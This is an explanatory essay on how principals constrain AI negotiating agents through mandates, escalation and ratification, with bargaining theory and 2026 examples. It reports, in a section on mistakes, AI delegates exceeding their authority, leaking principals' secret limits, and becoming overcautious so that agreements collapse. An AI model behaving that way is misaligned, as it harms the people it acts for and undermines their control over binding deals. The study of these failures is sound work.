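# Bounded mandates and approval requirements for AI agents that negotiate for others

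## Negotiating through an AI delegate

People often bargain through someone else. Home owners sell through estate agents, unions send officials to negotiate wages, and governments send diplomats to negotiate treaties. The principal is the person or organisation that will live with the result, and the delegate negotiates on the principal's behalf. The counterpart is the other side, which may negotiate for itself or through its own delegate.

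The delegate can now also be an AI agent, a program usually built on a large language model that reads messages, makes offers and, if its user allows it, closes deals. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic study of such agents by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, predicts that people will use them for the same reasons they use human intermediaries. The agent's time may cost less than the principal's, the agent may be better at the task, or the principal may want to stay anonymous. Cheap delegates also make it worth haggling over things that nobody would have bothered with before. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), large companies such as Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI negotiators to agree binding terms on more supplier contracts than a human team could handle.

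### Reservation values and the zone of agreement

In the simplest case, one seller and one buyer negotiate only a price. The seller would accept any price above 60, and the buyer would pay up to 100. These two figures are the parties' reservation values, the worst terms each would accept rather than have no deal. A reservation value usually depends on what the party can do without the deal. The seller may have a standing offer of 60 from somebody else, and the buyer may know of a similar item on sale for 100.

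The zone of agreement is the set of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. Here it consists of the prices between 60 and 100, so it is 40 wide. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI negotiators, puts the buyer's interest into a formula: the buyer gains the reservation value minus the price if there is a deal, and 0 if there is none. The seller's gain is the mirror image. At a price *p*, then:

- the seller gains *p* − 60
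- the buyer gains 100 − *p*
- together they gain 40, whatever *p* is.

The price determines how the two sides split the 40 but does not change the total. At a price of 80, each side gains 20. At 70, the seller gains 10 and the buyer gains 30. If they fail to agree, neither side gains anything. This is a deadlock, a failure to agree even though the reservation values leave room for a deal. If the buyer would pay at most 50, no price suits both sides, and the seller is right to walk away.

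Neither side normally knows the other's reservation value, and each has good reason to hide its own. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measured how much a delegate loses by revealing it. In the benchmark's 1,764 scenarios, which include refunds, medical bills and rental deposits, an agent negotiates for a simulated principal against a scripted counterpart. A careful rule-based delegate captured on average 70% of the available gain above the principal's reservation value. When Liu added one sentence to its messages revealing that value, the gain fell to zero, because the counterpart offered exactly that value and would not move. This is a worst case, since Liu made the counterpart harsher than today's language models, which often fail to exploit such a disclosure.

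Most real deals involve more than price. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of a house sale, where the seller cares mainly about the price and speed of the sale, while the buyer may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the local schools. The zone of agreement is then a set of packages of terms rather than a range of prices, and the buyer has far more to explain to a delegate than the seller does.

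### Mandate, escalation and ratification

A principal can constrain a delegate before the bargaining, during it or after it.

The mandate is the range within which the delegate may offer or accept terms without asking. The seller in the example might tell the delegate to accept any price of 75 or more. The delegate can then close at 75 but not at 70, although the seller would rather sell at 70 than not sell. Mandate width is the part of the zone of agreement that the mandate lets the delegate accept, in this case 25 out of 40. A floor of 60 would raise the width to the full 40. The seller cannot calculate this width because it depends on the buyer's limit of 100, which the seller does not know.

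In escalation, the delegate refers a decision to the principal during bargaining, under a rule the principal set beforehand. The seller might add to the floor of 75 an instruction to report any offer between 60 and 75. Liu's simulated principals give their delegates this kind of instruction. The delegate may accept offers above one threshold on its own, must never accept offers below the reservation value, and must ask first about offers in between. Asking uses up one of the delegate's ten turns. An escalation rule need not concern price. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, suggests the rule "nothing nonrefundable without asking me" for an agent that books travel.

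Under the last constraint, ratification, the delegate's tentative deal becomes binding only when the principal, or another body with the power to do so, approves it. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) includes a transcript in which an agent provisionally agrees to give the other side $43 and keep $57 for its user, then asks the user to approve that split. The user approves because $57 is better than getting nothing if there is no deal. The user had already told the agent to accept $43 if the other side would not take $42, so most of the decision was made before the formal approval. Principals often combine constraints in this way.

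Suppose that the buyer offers 70. What happens next depends on which constraint the seller chose:

| Constraint | When it applies | The seller's instruction | Result of an offer of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Before bargaining | "Accept 75 or more." | The delegate refuses. If the buyer will not go higher, there is no sale. |
| Escalation | During bargaining | "Ask me about anything between 60 and 75." | The delegate asks. The seller can accept, refuse or send it back with new instructions. |
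| Ratification | After bargaining | "Get the best deal you can and bring it to me." | The delegate may agree at 70. The seller then approves or rejects the finished deal. |

The common phrase "human in the loop" covers both escalation and ratification, which have different consequences. A seller who turns down 70 during the talks can tell the delegate to try for 78, but turning it down at ratification overturns a deal that the buyer thought was done, perhaps after the buyer had sent other sellers away. The two also place different demands on the principal's time, since ratification requires the principal to review every deal and escalation only the cases that meet a set condition.

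### Practice in 2026

Current systems vary widely in how often they involve the user. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents acting for 69 employees closed 186 deals without ever consulting them, though Anthropic does not recommend this outside the experiment. ChatGPT Wallet, a payment tool for AI agents, is at the other extreme. It requires a security check by the user for every purchase, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026).

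Amazon's store for business software, AWS Marketplace, lies in between. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reports that since November 2026 customers have been able to give an agent a budget for certain products and decide which purchases must go to a person. For example, an agent building a company website may need a sign-in service from an outside vendor. Previously it might have had to wait for someone to approve the purchase. Now it can choose a vendor, start a free trial and perhaps pay for a month while it builds a prototype. The head of the marketplace, Matt Yanchyshyn, told Shao that customers can require a human handoff for every purchase or let agents buy whole categories of product alone. Bill Fitzgerald of the compliance company Vanta expects agents to make small, frequent purchases by themselves and people to stay involved in deals of seven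 figures and up.

The payment networks are building similar controls for consumers. Visa and OpenAI plan to let users set spending caps, restrict which merchants an agent may use and require approval, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa expects consumers to give final approval for most purchases at first.

Few in the industry expect users to keep approving every purchase. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, categories or periods. A mandate set in advance would then replace approval of each purchase. Wagman thinks it should, and calls an agent that needs approval for every purchase "a faster checkout button, not an agent." Yanchyshyn argues that AI tools can change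 from one week to the next, so companies cannot wait months for a purchase to clear.

These arguments weigh time against safety, which makes sense for shopping at fixed prices, where no constraint on the buyer's agent can improve the price. But both sides bargain over the terms of a supplier contract, so a limit on one side's delegate may change what the other side is willing to offer.

### Better terms and protection from mistakes

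Constraints on a delegate can improve the principal's terms, but they can also block good deals, so the two effects have to be considered together. The seller's floor of 75 shows both. A buyer who would pay 100, and who learns that the delegate cannot go below 75, has no reason to hold out for 65, and the price may well end up above 80. The political scientist Robert Putnam saw this advantage in a small win-set, his term for all the deals that would gain approval on one side. But if the buyer would pay no more than 70, the same floor prevents a sale that would have left the two sides better off by 10 in total. The seller has to set the floor without knowing how much the buyer would pay.

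The difficulty remains even if the seller keeps the final say. Under escalation or ratification, the seller can save the sale at 70 by approving it, but a buyer who expects approval has little reason to offer more.

Principals also limit their delegates because delegates make mistakes. Liu tested 17 language models and checked each agreement against three duties taken from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. The delegate must not accept terms worse than the principal's limit, must stay within its authority and must keep the principal's secrets. Of the 13,755 agreements, 48% broke at least one of these duties, ranging from 18% for the best model to 96% for the worst. Sixteen of the 17 models revealed the principal's limit to the counterpart more often than they accepted terms worse than it. When the simulated principal tightened the limit partway through, 13% of the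 later agreements met only the old limit.

The models Liu tested all had openly available weights and at most 120 billion parameters, and they ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning. The strongest models of late 2026 may do much better. But better rule-following would not prevent another kind of mistake, in which the delegate respects every limit and still gets the wrong result. Wagman imagines a family that gives an agent $5,000 to plan a holiday. The agent stays within budget but books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that drops the checked bags.

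Shahidi and colleagues trace such failures to two causes: principals cannot state everything they want, and agents misread what principals do state. The first cause seems to matter a lot. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees sent agents to trade books for them after a chat of about five minutes. The agents' rankings of the books matched their owners' on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they served, not because they traded badly. A price limit cannot make up for this lack of knowledge, but an owner who sees the deal before it binds at least has a chance to notice that the agent misjudged what they wanted.

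The seller needs different limits to protect against a delegate's mistakes and to gain bargaining power. To protect against mistakes, the seller needs a floor of 60 and no higher. That floor never blocks a sale the seller wants, and it works even if the buyer doesn't know about it. To push the price up, the seller needs a floor above 60, has to give up some acceptable sales, and depends much more on what the buyer knows and believes. The case for protection should also weaken as delegates improve. With a flawless delegate, the seller would have no mistakes to fear but might still gain by limiting what the delegate can accept.

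Protective measures also lead to lost deals if they make the delegate too cautious. Liu gave one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, a set of protective instructions from an earlier benchmark called PrincipalBench. The model committed fewer breaches, but the share of its negotiations that ended in agreement fell from 59% to 26%. The share that ended correctly and without a breach also fell, by 7 percentage points. Liu also tested a software guard that checked binding steps. It removed nearly all the unauthorised agreements but had no effect on leaks because it did not inspect the delegate's messages.

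A count of lost deals is hard to interpret without knowing the parties' reservation values. If a seller's reservation value is 60, the seller avoids a loss of 5 when the delegate rejects an offer of 55, but misses a gain of 10 when it rejects a final offer of 70.

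## Why narrow limits can win a better deal or prevent one

Suppose a seller will accept no less than 60, a buyer will pay no more than 100, and both know these reservation values. They still do not know what price to settle on, because at any price at least one of them would concede more rather than lose the sale, and the other knows it. A seller who asks for 90, for example, would take 85 if pressed. The economist Thomas Schelling concluded in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that the reservation values alone cannot explain the price, so he looked to tactics. He was most interested in the tactic of giving up one's own freedom to concede.

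### Schelling on the power to bind oneself

Schelling described the paradox that in bargaining "weakness is often strength." In his main example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay only $16,000. Saying so achieves nothing, because the seller knows the house is worth more to the buyer. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Even at a price of $16,001, the house would then cost the buyer over $21,000, more than it is worth to them, so they would refuse. A seller who has seen the bet can only take $16,000 or keep the house.

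A delegate can serve the same purpose as the bet. Schelling imagines a buying agent whose board of directors has authorised $16,000 "but not a cent more" and cannot meet again for several months. If the seller learns all of this, the agent gets the house for $16,000, although the board might have paid more. If the agent had been free to decide, the seller could have talked the price up. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, which reprints the essay, Schelling (1980) questioned the usual advice to pick good negotiators and give them complete flexibility. He observed that negotiators themselves often recommend this.

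Delegates can also help because their own incentives differ from the principal's. An insurance company can threaten to go to court over a car accident more convincingly than the driver can, because the company has to protect its reputation for future accidents. Software has no career or salary at stake, so a principal using an AI delegate would have to rely mainly on fixed instructions.

Schelling thought people use the tactic all the time, knowingly or not. Union officials who want $2 an hour and expect an offer of $1.60 may stir up their members so much that the officials would lose their posts if they accepted much less than $2. They have reduced their own authority, and the employer now faces a strike they cannot call off. An American administration negotiating under a statute is in a similar position if Congress will not meet in time to change it.

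In these examples a bargainer either can retreat or cannot. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, treats the difficulty of retreating as a matter of degree. Two players announce demands simultaneously. If the demands are incompatible, each player either sticks to their own demand or accepts the other's offer, and the penalty for accepting grows with the size of the concession.

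Suppose the seller demands 90 and loses 0.6 in reputation for every unit of price conceded. If the buyer offers 70, the seller would gain 10 from the sale but lose 12 in reputation, so it prefers no sale. If the buyer offers 80, the seller would gain 20 and lose only 6, so it accepts. A harsher offer therefore strengthens the other side's commitment to its demand. Dutta finds that a larger penalty for conceding benefits the bargainer who bears it, as Schelling had argued.

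### Putnam's two-level game

Schelling wrote mostly about how a negotiator could create a constraint, while Robert Putnam studied negotiators who already have one because somebody at home must agree to the result. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) divides such a negotiation into two levels. At Level I, the negotiators bargain with each other and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each negotiator's constituents decide whether to ratify it.

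Putnam uses "ratify" for any decision a side needs to endorse the deal or carry it out. If a government agrees to an austerity programme and the unions refuse the cooperation it requires, ratification has failed even without a vote. The scheme also applies to negotiations between unions and employers, or between parties forming a coalition. Its one strict rule is that constituents can only say yes or no. If they amend the deal, the talks reopen because the other side has to agree to the change.

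The win-set of a group of constituents contains every Level I agreement that would gain the necessary majority in a yes-or-no vote. For a seller who decides alone, it is every price of 60 or more. The buyer's win-set is every price up to 100, and any deal has to lie in both.

Putnam argued that larger win-sets make agreement more likely because they are more likely to overlap. But the larger the other side believes a negotiator's win-set to be, the harder it can push. A negotiator with a small win-set can welcome a proposal and still turn it down, saying that the people at home would never approve it.

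He drew both effects on a single line marked with letters, which the seller's prices can replace here. At first, both sides could approve any price from 60 to 100. Suppose the seller is a partnership that starts to require a larger majority, which raises the lowest price that would pass to 90. The remaining prices, from 90 to 100, all favour the seller. Encouraged, the partners then require unanimity, and the lowest price that would pass rises to 105. That is above the buyer's limit of 100, so the win-sets no longer overlap and the partners cannot make a sale.

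The other side presses a negotiator harder when it thinks the negotiator's win-set is large, but the chance of agreement depends on the win-set's actual size. A negotiator would therefore like a large win-set that looks small to the other side. Putnam expected negotiators to understate their win-sets for this reason, and thought their claims would often be plausible because each knows more about its own side than the other does.

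Three things determine a win-set's size in Putnam's account:

- **What the constituents want, and what they lose without a deal.** Those who lose little can afford to reject more. Putnam expects workers in two-income households to be readier to strike than sole breadwinners, so a union of such workers would accept fewer offers.
- **The rules for approval.** A two-thirds requirement almost always leaves a smaller win-set than a simple majority. Strong party discipline enlarges it. A dictator can get nearly anything approved, and for that reason cannot easily plead that the public would refuse.
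- **What the negotiators do.** A negotiator can enlarge the win-set by offering wavering constituents something in return for their support, or shrink it by rallying them against concessions. Constituents who have been roused in this way may later reject a compromise that the negotiator needs.

Small win-sets also raise the risk that negotiators will agree to a deal that one of them then fails to get approved. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, to distinguish it from the deliberate cheating that most game theory studies. Even the risk of it does harm, because a counterpart who doubts that a deal will pass values it less and asks for more in return. So the negotiator has to claim both that the proposed deal is certain to pass and that anything slightly better for the counterpart would fail. Putnam calls a win-set that fits this description "kinky." A seller would have one if a price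 of 90 were sure to be approved and 89 sure to be refused.

A mandate can rule out deals that the principal would accept, whereas Putnam's constituents would reject any deal outside their win-set. A floor of 75 stops the delegate from accepting 70, but the seller would still sell at that price. The floor can give the seller the leverage of a small win-set only if the buyer expects that the seller will not step in and approve the lower price. Schelling's board helped its agent because it could not meet for months. The owner of an AI agent can usually answer a message within minutes, so it is harder for the owner to claim that nothing can be done.

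### When the seller knows what the buyer will pay

The argument works best when both sides know both reservation values. Assume that without special limits they split the difference and agree on 80. Assume also that a floor only rules out lower prices, so that if the midpoint is below the floor, the parties settle on the floor, provided the buyer is willing to pay that much.

The seller now gives the delegate a floor of 90 and makes sure the buyer knows it. The buyer can pay 90 and gain 10 or walk away and gain nothing, so the buyer pays 90. The seller's gain rises from 20 to 30 and the buyer's falls from 20 to 10, so their joint gain is still 40.

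By the same reasoning, a perfectly calculating buyer would accept a floor of 99, which leaves a gain of only 1, but real people often refuse such small gains. Schelling allowed for a seller who withholds the house "in sheer spite", and laboratory studies of take-it-or-leave-it offers regularly find that people reject offers of a fifth of the money or less. A floor of 90 leaves the buyer a quarter of the gains, which is not much more than a fifth.

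Four premises stand behind the rise from 80 to 90:

1. The limit is real. Neither the delegate nor the seller will go below 90.
2. The buyer knows about the limit and believes it.
3. The buyer can still accept, because 90 is less than the buyer's own limit of 100.
4. The buyer has not adopted an incompatible limit.

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, created these conditions in one part of a laboratory experiment with 288 students in Jena. Pairs divided €12. In the basic game, a proposer suggested a division while the responder privately chose the smallest share he or she would accept. If the offer fell short, the proposer received €2 and the responder nothing. In another version, the responder could first announce a binding minimum, which the proposer saw before making an offer. Purely self-interested responders should have demanded €10, since that left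 the proposer €2, the same as without a deal.

Most responders instead demanded about half of the money, or slightly more. Across this version and another in which both players could commit, responders still earned an average of €1.24 more per round than in the basic game. Theory predicted that proposers would lose what responders gained, but by the last of the 16 rounds proposers were earning about as much as in the basic game. Far fewer negotiations failed with these visible, moderate limits, because proposers no longer had to guess what responders would accept.

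The limits in that experiment applied to the bargainers themselves. Chlaß and Miettinen also describe an earlier experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy in which players sent delegates. Either side gained by sending a delegate when the other could see the delegate's incentives.

### Limits that are not real or not known

If the first premise fails, the gain disappears. Suppose the seller would drop the floor of 90 after hearing of a firm offer of 80. A buyer who expects this offers 80 and waits. The price is then the same as it would have been without the floor, but the parties take longer to reach it.

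Even a formal commitment may be weaker than it looks, as Schelling noticed about the bet on the house. The third party who took the bet receives nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can threaten to sell at that price and offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. The third party should accept, which would free the buyer to pay more. The bet moves the negotiation to the third party, so it helps the buyer only if that person is hard to reach or has reasons not to give in.

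A limit on one term also leaves the others open. Schelling pointed out that a union committed to a wage figure can back down by accepting fringe benefits that are hard to convert into wages, and that having this option weakens the commitment. A delegate with a price floor of 90 could likewise agree to 90 and add free delivery and a warranty that together cost the seller 10, leaving the seller no better off than at 80.

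People seem reluctant to bind themselves firmly even when they can. In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, Chen, Wang and Zong (2023) let responders choose both a minimum acceptable offer and the penalty they would pay for accepting less. Fewer than 40% chose a penalty large enough to make the minimum fully credible, although proposers were more likely to give in to those who did.

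The second premise, that the other side knows about the limit, is just as necessary. A buyer who doesn't know about the floor will take the delegate's refusal of 80 for ordinary haggling. The buyer may eventually offer 90 but may also leave first, and the seller then loses a sale that disclosing the floor would have secured. Schelling called such a commitment a "needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other side can see and understand it.

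### When the seller does not know what the buyer will pay

The seller's floor of 90 worked because the seller knew that the buyer would pay up to 100. If the seller knows only that the buyer's reservation value is equally likely to lie anywhere from 60 to 100, the third premise, that the buyer can still accept, is no longer certain.

Under the earlier pricing rule, the parties agree on the midpoint between 60 and the buyer's value, or on the floor if the floor is higher. The rule assumes that the seller learns the buyer's value during the bargaining, after setting the floor. The buyer's value exceeds 60 by an amount *w*, which lies between 0 and 40 and averages 20. Without a narrow limit, the parties share *w* equally, so each expects to gain 10.

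Now let the floor be 60 + *x*, with *x* no greater than 20. The result depends on the buyer:

- If *w* is below *x*, the buyer cannot afford the floor and there is no sale.
- If *w* is between *x* and 2*x*, the midpoint is below the floor. The buyer pays the floor and the seller gains *x*. This happens with probability *x*/40, so it adds *x*²/40 to the seller's expected gain.
- If *w* is above 2*x*, the midpoint is above the floor and the seller gains *w*/2, as before. This happens with probability (40 − 2*x*)/40, and the gain averages (*x* + 20)/2. It adds (400 − *x*²)/40.

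The two *x*² terms cancel, so the seller's expected gain is 400/40 = 10 for every floor from 60 to 80. For example, if the seller raises the floor from 70 to 71, buyers with values between about 70 and 80 pay 1 more. They are a quarter of all buyers, so the seller gains about 0.25 on average. But the seller also loses the buyers with values between 70 and 71. They are one in forty, and each would have brought a gain of 10, so the average loss is also about 0.25, which offsets the gain.

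The buyer and the two sides together do lose. A sale takes place with probability (40 − *x*)/40, and when it does, the joint gain averages (40 + *x*)/2. The expected joint gain is therefore

(40 − *x*)(40 + *x*)/80 = 20 − *x*²/80.

At a floor of 80, *x* is 20. Half of the deals disappear, and the joint gain falls from 20 to 15. The seller's expected gain is still 10, but it is now an even chance of 20 or nothing. The buyer's expected gain falls from 10 to 5. Above 80, the seller's expected gain falls too, because every buyer who can afford the floor already pays exactly the floor. At a floor of 90, it is 7.5.

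A floor can do more for the seller if the delegate bargains as though the floor were its cost. The delegate then splits the difference between the floor and the most the buyer would pay, so the floor raises the price in every sale. With a floor of 70 and a buyer who would pay up to 100, the price is 85 instead of 80.

On each sale the seller now gains (*x* + *w*)/2. Among the buyers who can afford the floor, *w* averages (*x* + 40)/2, so the average gain per sale is (40 + 3*x*)/4. Multiplying by the probability of a sale gives the seller's expected gain:

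(40 − *x*)(40 + 3*x*)/160.

This expression is zero at *x* = 40 and at *x* = −40/3 and peaks halfway between, at *x* = 40/3. The best floor is therefore about 73.3. It raises the seller's expected gain from 10 to 13.3, but it prevents a third of the deals. The buyer's expected gain falls from 10 to 4.4, and the joint gain falls from 20 to 17.8.

| Floor | Share of deals that survive | Joint gain | Seller's gain if the floor only rules out lower prices | Seller's gain if the delegate treats the floor as its cost |
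|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 70 | 75% | 18.8 | 10 | 13.1 |
| 73.3 | 67% | 17.8 | 10 | 13.3 |
| 80 | 50% | 15 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 90 | 25% | 8.8 | 7.5 | 8.1 |

Whether a narrow mandate helps thus depends heavily on how the counterpart responds to it. The figures in the last column hold only if the buyer accepts the floor as the starting point for splitting the difference. A buyer who knows that the seller's true limit is 60, and who sees 73.3 as a tactic, has no reason to do so. Schelling also doubted that anyone could convincingly commit to an unrounded number. He thought a commitment was more convincing if the figure was round or followed from a principle.

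The result also depends on how much the seller knows. If the buyer's value were equally likely to lie anywhere from 90 to 100, a floor of 90 would lose no deals, and the seller's expected gain would rise from 17.5 to 30 even under the less favourable pricing rule. A narrow limit therefore carries little risk for a seller with good information about the market, but a seller who is guessing may lose half of the sales and gain nothing on average.

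The averages also assume that the seller cares only about the expected gain and loses only the sale if the deal fails. A seller who needs the money, or wants to deal with the same buyer again, would do better with a lower floor than these averages suggest.

### When both sides bind themselves

The fourth premise fails if the buyer also uses a narrow mandate. Suppose again that the values are known to be 60 and 100, and that each principal chooses between a wide mandate and a narrow one. The seller's narrow mandate has a floor of 90, and the buyer's has a ceiling of 70. Each principal chooses without seeing the other's choice and cannot change the mandate later.

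| | Buyer's mandate is wide | Buyer's ceiling is 70 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller's mandate is wide** | Price 80. Each gains 20. | Price 70. Seller gains 10, buyer 30. |
| **Seller's floor is 90** | Price 90. Seller gains 30, buyer 10. | No deal. Each gains 0. |

This is the game of Chicken. If the buyer's mandate is wide, the seller gets 30 with a narrow mandate and 20 with a wide one. If the buyer's mandate is narrow, the seller gets 10 with a wide mandate and 0 with a narrow one. The game has two stable outcomes, each with one side narrow and the other wide, and each side would like to be the narrow one.

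There is also an equilibrium in which both sides choose at random. Let *q* be the probability that the buyer is narrow. A wide mandate gives the seller 20 with probability 1 − *q* and 10 with probability *q*, or 20 − 10*q* on average. A narrow mandate gives 30 with probability 1 − *q* and otherwise nothing, or 30 − 30*q*. The seller is willing to choose at random only if the two are equal:

20 − 10*q* = 30 − 30*q*, so *q* = 1/2.

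The buyer's calculation is the same, so each side uses a narrow mandate half the time. Both do so in a quarter of negotiations, which then end in deadlock. Each side expects 15, compared with 20 if neither used a narrow mandate. A seller gains 10 from being able to bind itself when the buyer can't, but each side is 5 worse off when both can.

More ambitious limits make deadlock more likely and lower what both sides expect, because each side gains more from being the only narrow one, so both choose to be narrow more often. If the floor is 80 + *k* and the ceiling is 80 − *k*, the same calculation gives *q* = *k*/20, and each side expects 20 − *k*²/20. With a floor of 85 and a ceiling of 75, about 6% of negotiations end in deadlock and each side expects 18.75. With a floor of 95 and a ceiling of 65, 56% end in deadlock and each side expects 8.75.

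Schelling described the same danger with two people who bargain by letter. Each letter binds its writer on signing, but the other person learns of it only on delivery. If both sign before either letter arrives, they are stuck with incompatible positions. Two people who set up their AI agents separately and cannot see each other's settings are in much the same situation. If one side could commit first and show it, the other would do best to stay flexible, and the first side would get the price it committed to. Both sides therefore have a reason to commit quickly. Schelling added that bargainers known to be out of reach have an advantage, because a message about the other side's commitment cannot reach them and deter them from making their own.

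The calculation gives each side only two options, but people can also choose moderate limits, so it does not predict how often real negotiations will fail. In Chlaß and Miettinen's third version of the game, both players could announce a binding minimum at the same time. The proposers did so even though, on a strict reading of the theory, they had nothing to gain. By the later rounds, nearly everybody on both sides demanded €5 or €6 of the €12. Such demands are compatible, and almost every pair reached a deal. In the seller's case, the equivalent would be a floor of 80 and a ceiling of 80.

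Dutta's model supports the same conclusion. Its players can choose any demand and can bargain again after a failed round. If they always renegotiate when both would gain from it, they agree at once. As the cost of conceding grows very large, their demands settle on a single division, which depends on each player's patience and on the relative costs of conceding. In other equilibria, the players start with extreme demands, soften them, and agree only after a delay.

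In each of these hopeful results, the players know exactly how much there is to divide, and strangers can easily find an equal split of €12. A seller and a buyer who do not know each other's limits have no such obvious meeting point, and a floor that the seller considers moderate may be above anything the buyer can pay. People also do not always take the other side's commitment into account. Chlaß and Miettinen report that in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, responders' commitments did not change when they learned of the proposer's.

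The number of parties also matters, as does whether all of them must consent. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, a theoretical study, models a group in which each member can declare in advance that it will reject any proposal that gives it less than a certain share. If everyone must consent, there is always an equilibrium in which the group wastes some of the gains, and the group can avoid this only if it is small enough and the declarations are likely enough to bind. If a majority can decide, every equilibrium is efficient. One likely reason is that a majority can leave out a member who demands too much, which is impossible in a two-party negotiation because each side has a veto.

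### Limits that rule out good deals

In all these cases the seller's floor excludes only low prices, which the seller likes least. Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, objects that a smaller win-set may rule out good outcomes as well as bad ones. In that case, we cannot tell from its size alone whether it helps or hurts the negotiator.

A narrower mandate can hurt both sides when a deal has more than one term. Suppose the buyer would like to pay two months late, which would cost the seller 4 and be worth 12 to the buyer. With payment on delivery, the two sides have 40 to share, and each gains 20 at a price of 80. With late payment, they have 48 to share, and each gains 24 at a price of 88. If the seller tells the delegate to insist on payment on delivery, each side gains 4 less, and the instruction gives the seller no leverage over the price to make up for the loss.

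Putnam saw a related problem in organisations that let each department set the limits on its own subject. The department that cares most about an issue usually takes the most extreme position on it. In the American preparations for the Law of the Sea talks, the Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining rights. Putnam warned that if every department sets the position on its own issue, almost certainly no other country could approve the resulting package. A company could easily create the same problem for an AI delegate by letting its legal, finance and purchasing departments each add their own hard limits.

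Instructions can exclude deals that the principal's own side would have approved, even when a majority chose the instructions. Putnam gives an example with two possible agreements, A and B:

| Share of constituents | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | A | No agreement | B |
| 45% | B | No agreement | A |
| 10% | B | A | No agreement |

If the constituents vote on instructions before the talks, B beats A by 55% to 45%, and they may tell their negotiator to accept only B. But 55% also prefer A to no agreement. If the other side will accept only A, a negotiator with open instructions could agree to A and get it approved, while one bound to B would return without a deal.

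Humphreys does not reject Schelling's conclusion. In his formal model, a body that must approve the deal usually strengthens the negotiator it sides with, provided failing to reach a deal would hurt all parties. He also constructs an exception, in which the negotiators are impatient and disagree about which of two issues matters more. One has to change an offer to satisfy the approving body, and does so on the issue that matters less to that negotiator and more to the other. Both end up worse off than if they had not needed approval.

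## What a mandate fixes and how wide it should be

A floor price is a sufficient mandate when price is the only term to settle. A delegate that negotiates a whole contract also needs instructions on which terms it may discuss, how to weigh them against each other and where its authority ends. A complete mandate has five parts, which the table fills in for a seller who would accept 60 with payment on delivery and who loses 2 for each month the buyer delays payment.

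| Part | What it settles | The seller's instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Issues covered | Which terms the delegate may negotiate | "Price and payment date." |
| Hard limits | What the delegate must never accept | "No price below 60, and no payment later than two months after delivery." |
| Target | The result to aim for, which the delegate may give up | "Try for 85 on delivery." |
| Permitted trade-offs | How much of one term the delegate may give for another | "Each month of delay must add at least 2 to the price." |
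| Reserved acts | What only the principal may do | "Don't promise future sales or sign the buyer's own contract form." |

The rule on trade-offs matters even when every offer is within the limits. Suppose the buyer will pay either 82 on delivery or 84 after two months, and the delay costs the seller 4. The later payment is then worth 80 to the seller. A delegate that knew the limits but not the cost of delay would probably take the 84.

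People often state targets and hard limits in the same words. "I want 85 for it" could be either. If a seller hopes for 85 but would accept as little as 60, a delegate that treats 85 as a hard limit will refuse an offer of 80, and the seller will lose a gain of 20 over the minimum. A delegate that mistakes the 60 for a target may sell at 55, which is less than the seller would accept.

The list of issues also needs a rule for anything it leaves out. In Wagman's example of the family holiday, the budget limited spending but didn't mention luggage, and the agent gave up the checked bags. The safest rule is to leave every unlisted decision to the principal, though this takes some extra time because counterparts will raise points that nobody foresaw.

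Instructions about style are not part of the mandate, because they change how the delegate talks but not which deals it may close. One agent in Anthropic's Project Deal, an office marketplace where AI agents traded employees' belongings, had both kinds of instruction. For style, its owner, Rowan, wanted it to talk like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck." It advertised for a bike of any kind, offered up to $100, and mentioned some Halloween decorations and paintings as possible trades. It bought a folding bike in need of repair for $65. The bike, the $100 limit and the possible trades were matters for a mandate. The bike's condition was also a matter for the mandate, but "any kind" left it open.

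### Limits on each issue or on the whole package

Splitting a mandate into issues makes it tempting to set a separate limit on each one. Such limits can block the best trades.

For example, two parties, A and B, might have to divide two issues between them. A values all of issue one at 80 points and all of issue two at 20, while B values them at 20 and 80. If they split each issue evenly, each party gets 50 points. If A takes all of issue one and B takes all of issue two, each gets 80.

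A's principal might order the delegate to get at least half of every issue. This moderate-sounding order forbids the trade, because A would get none of issue two. An order to get at least 60 points in total would allow the trade.

The trouble with the half-of-everything rule is its shape more than its width. Assume that both sides get 0 points without a deal, so that practically every division lies in the zone of agreement. If A receives a share *a* of issue one and *b* of issue two, the rule requires *a* and *b* each to be at least 1/2, which allows a quarter of all possible divisions. Now compare an order to get at least 70 points in total:

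80*a* + 20*b* ≥ 70, so *a* ≥ 0.875 − 0.25*b*.

As *b* runs from 0 to 1, the smallest acceptable *a* averages 0.75, so this order also allows exactly a quarter of the divisions. But it guarantees A 70 points instead of 50, and B can get up to 82.5 points, compared with at most 50 under the half-of-everything rule. If B has another offer worth 55 points, the half-of-everything rule ends in deadlock, while requiring a total of 70 points for A leaves room for a deal.

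Low limits on each issue do less damage. If both sides insist on at least a share *f* of every issue, with *f* no more than 1/2, their best even trade gives each side 80(1 − *f*) + 20*f* = 80 − 60*f* points. Each side gets 74 points with a minimum share of 10% and 65 with a minimum of 25%.

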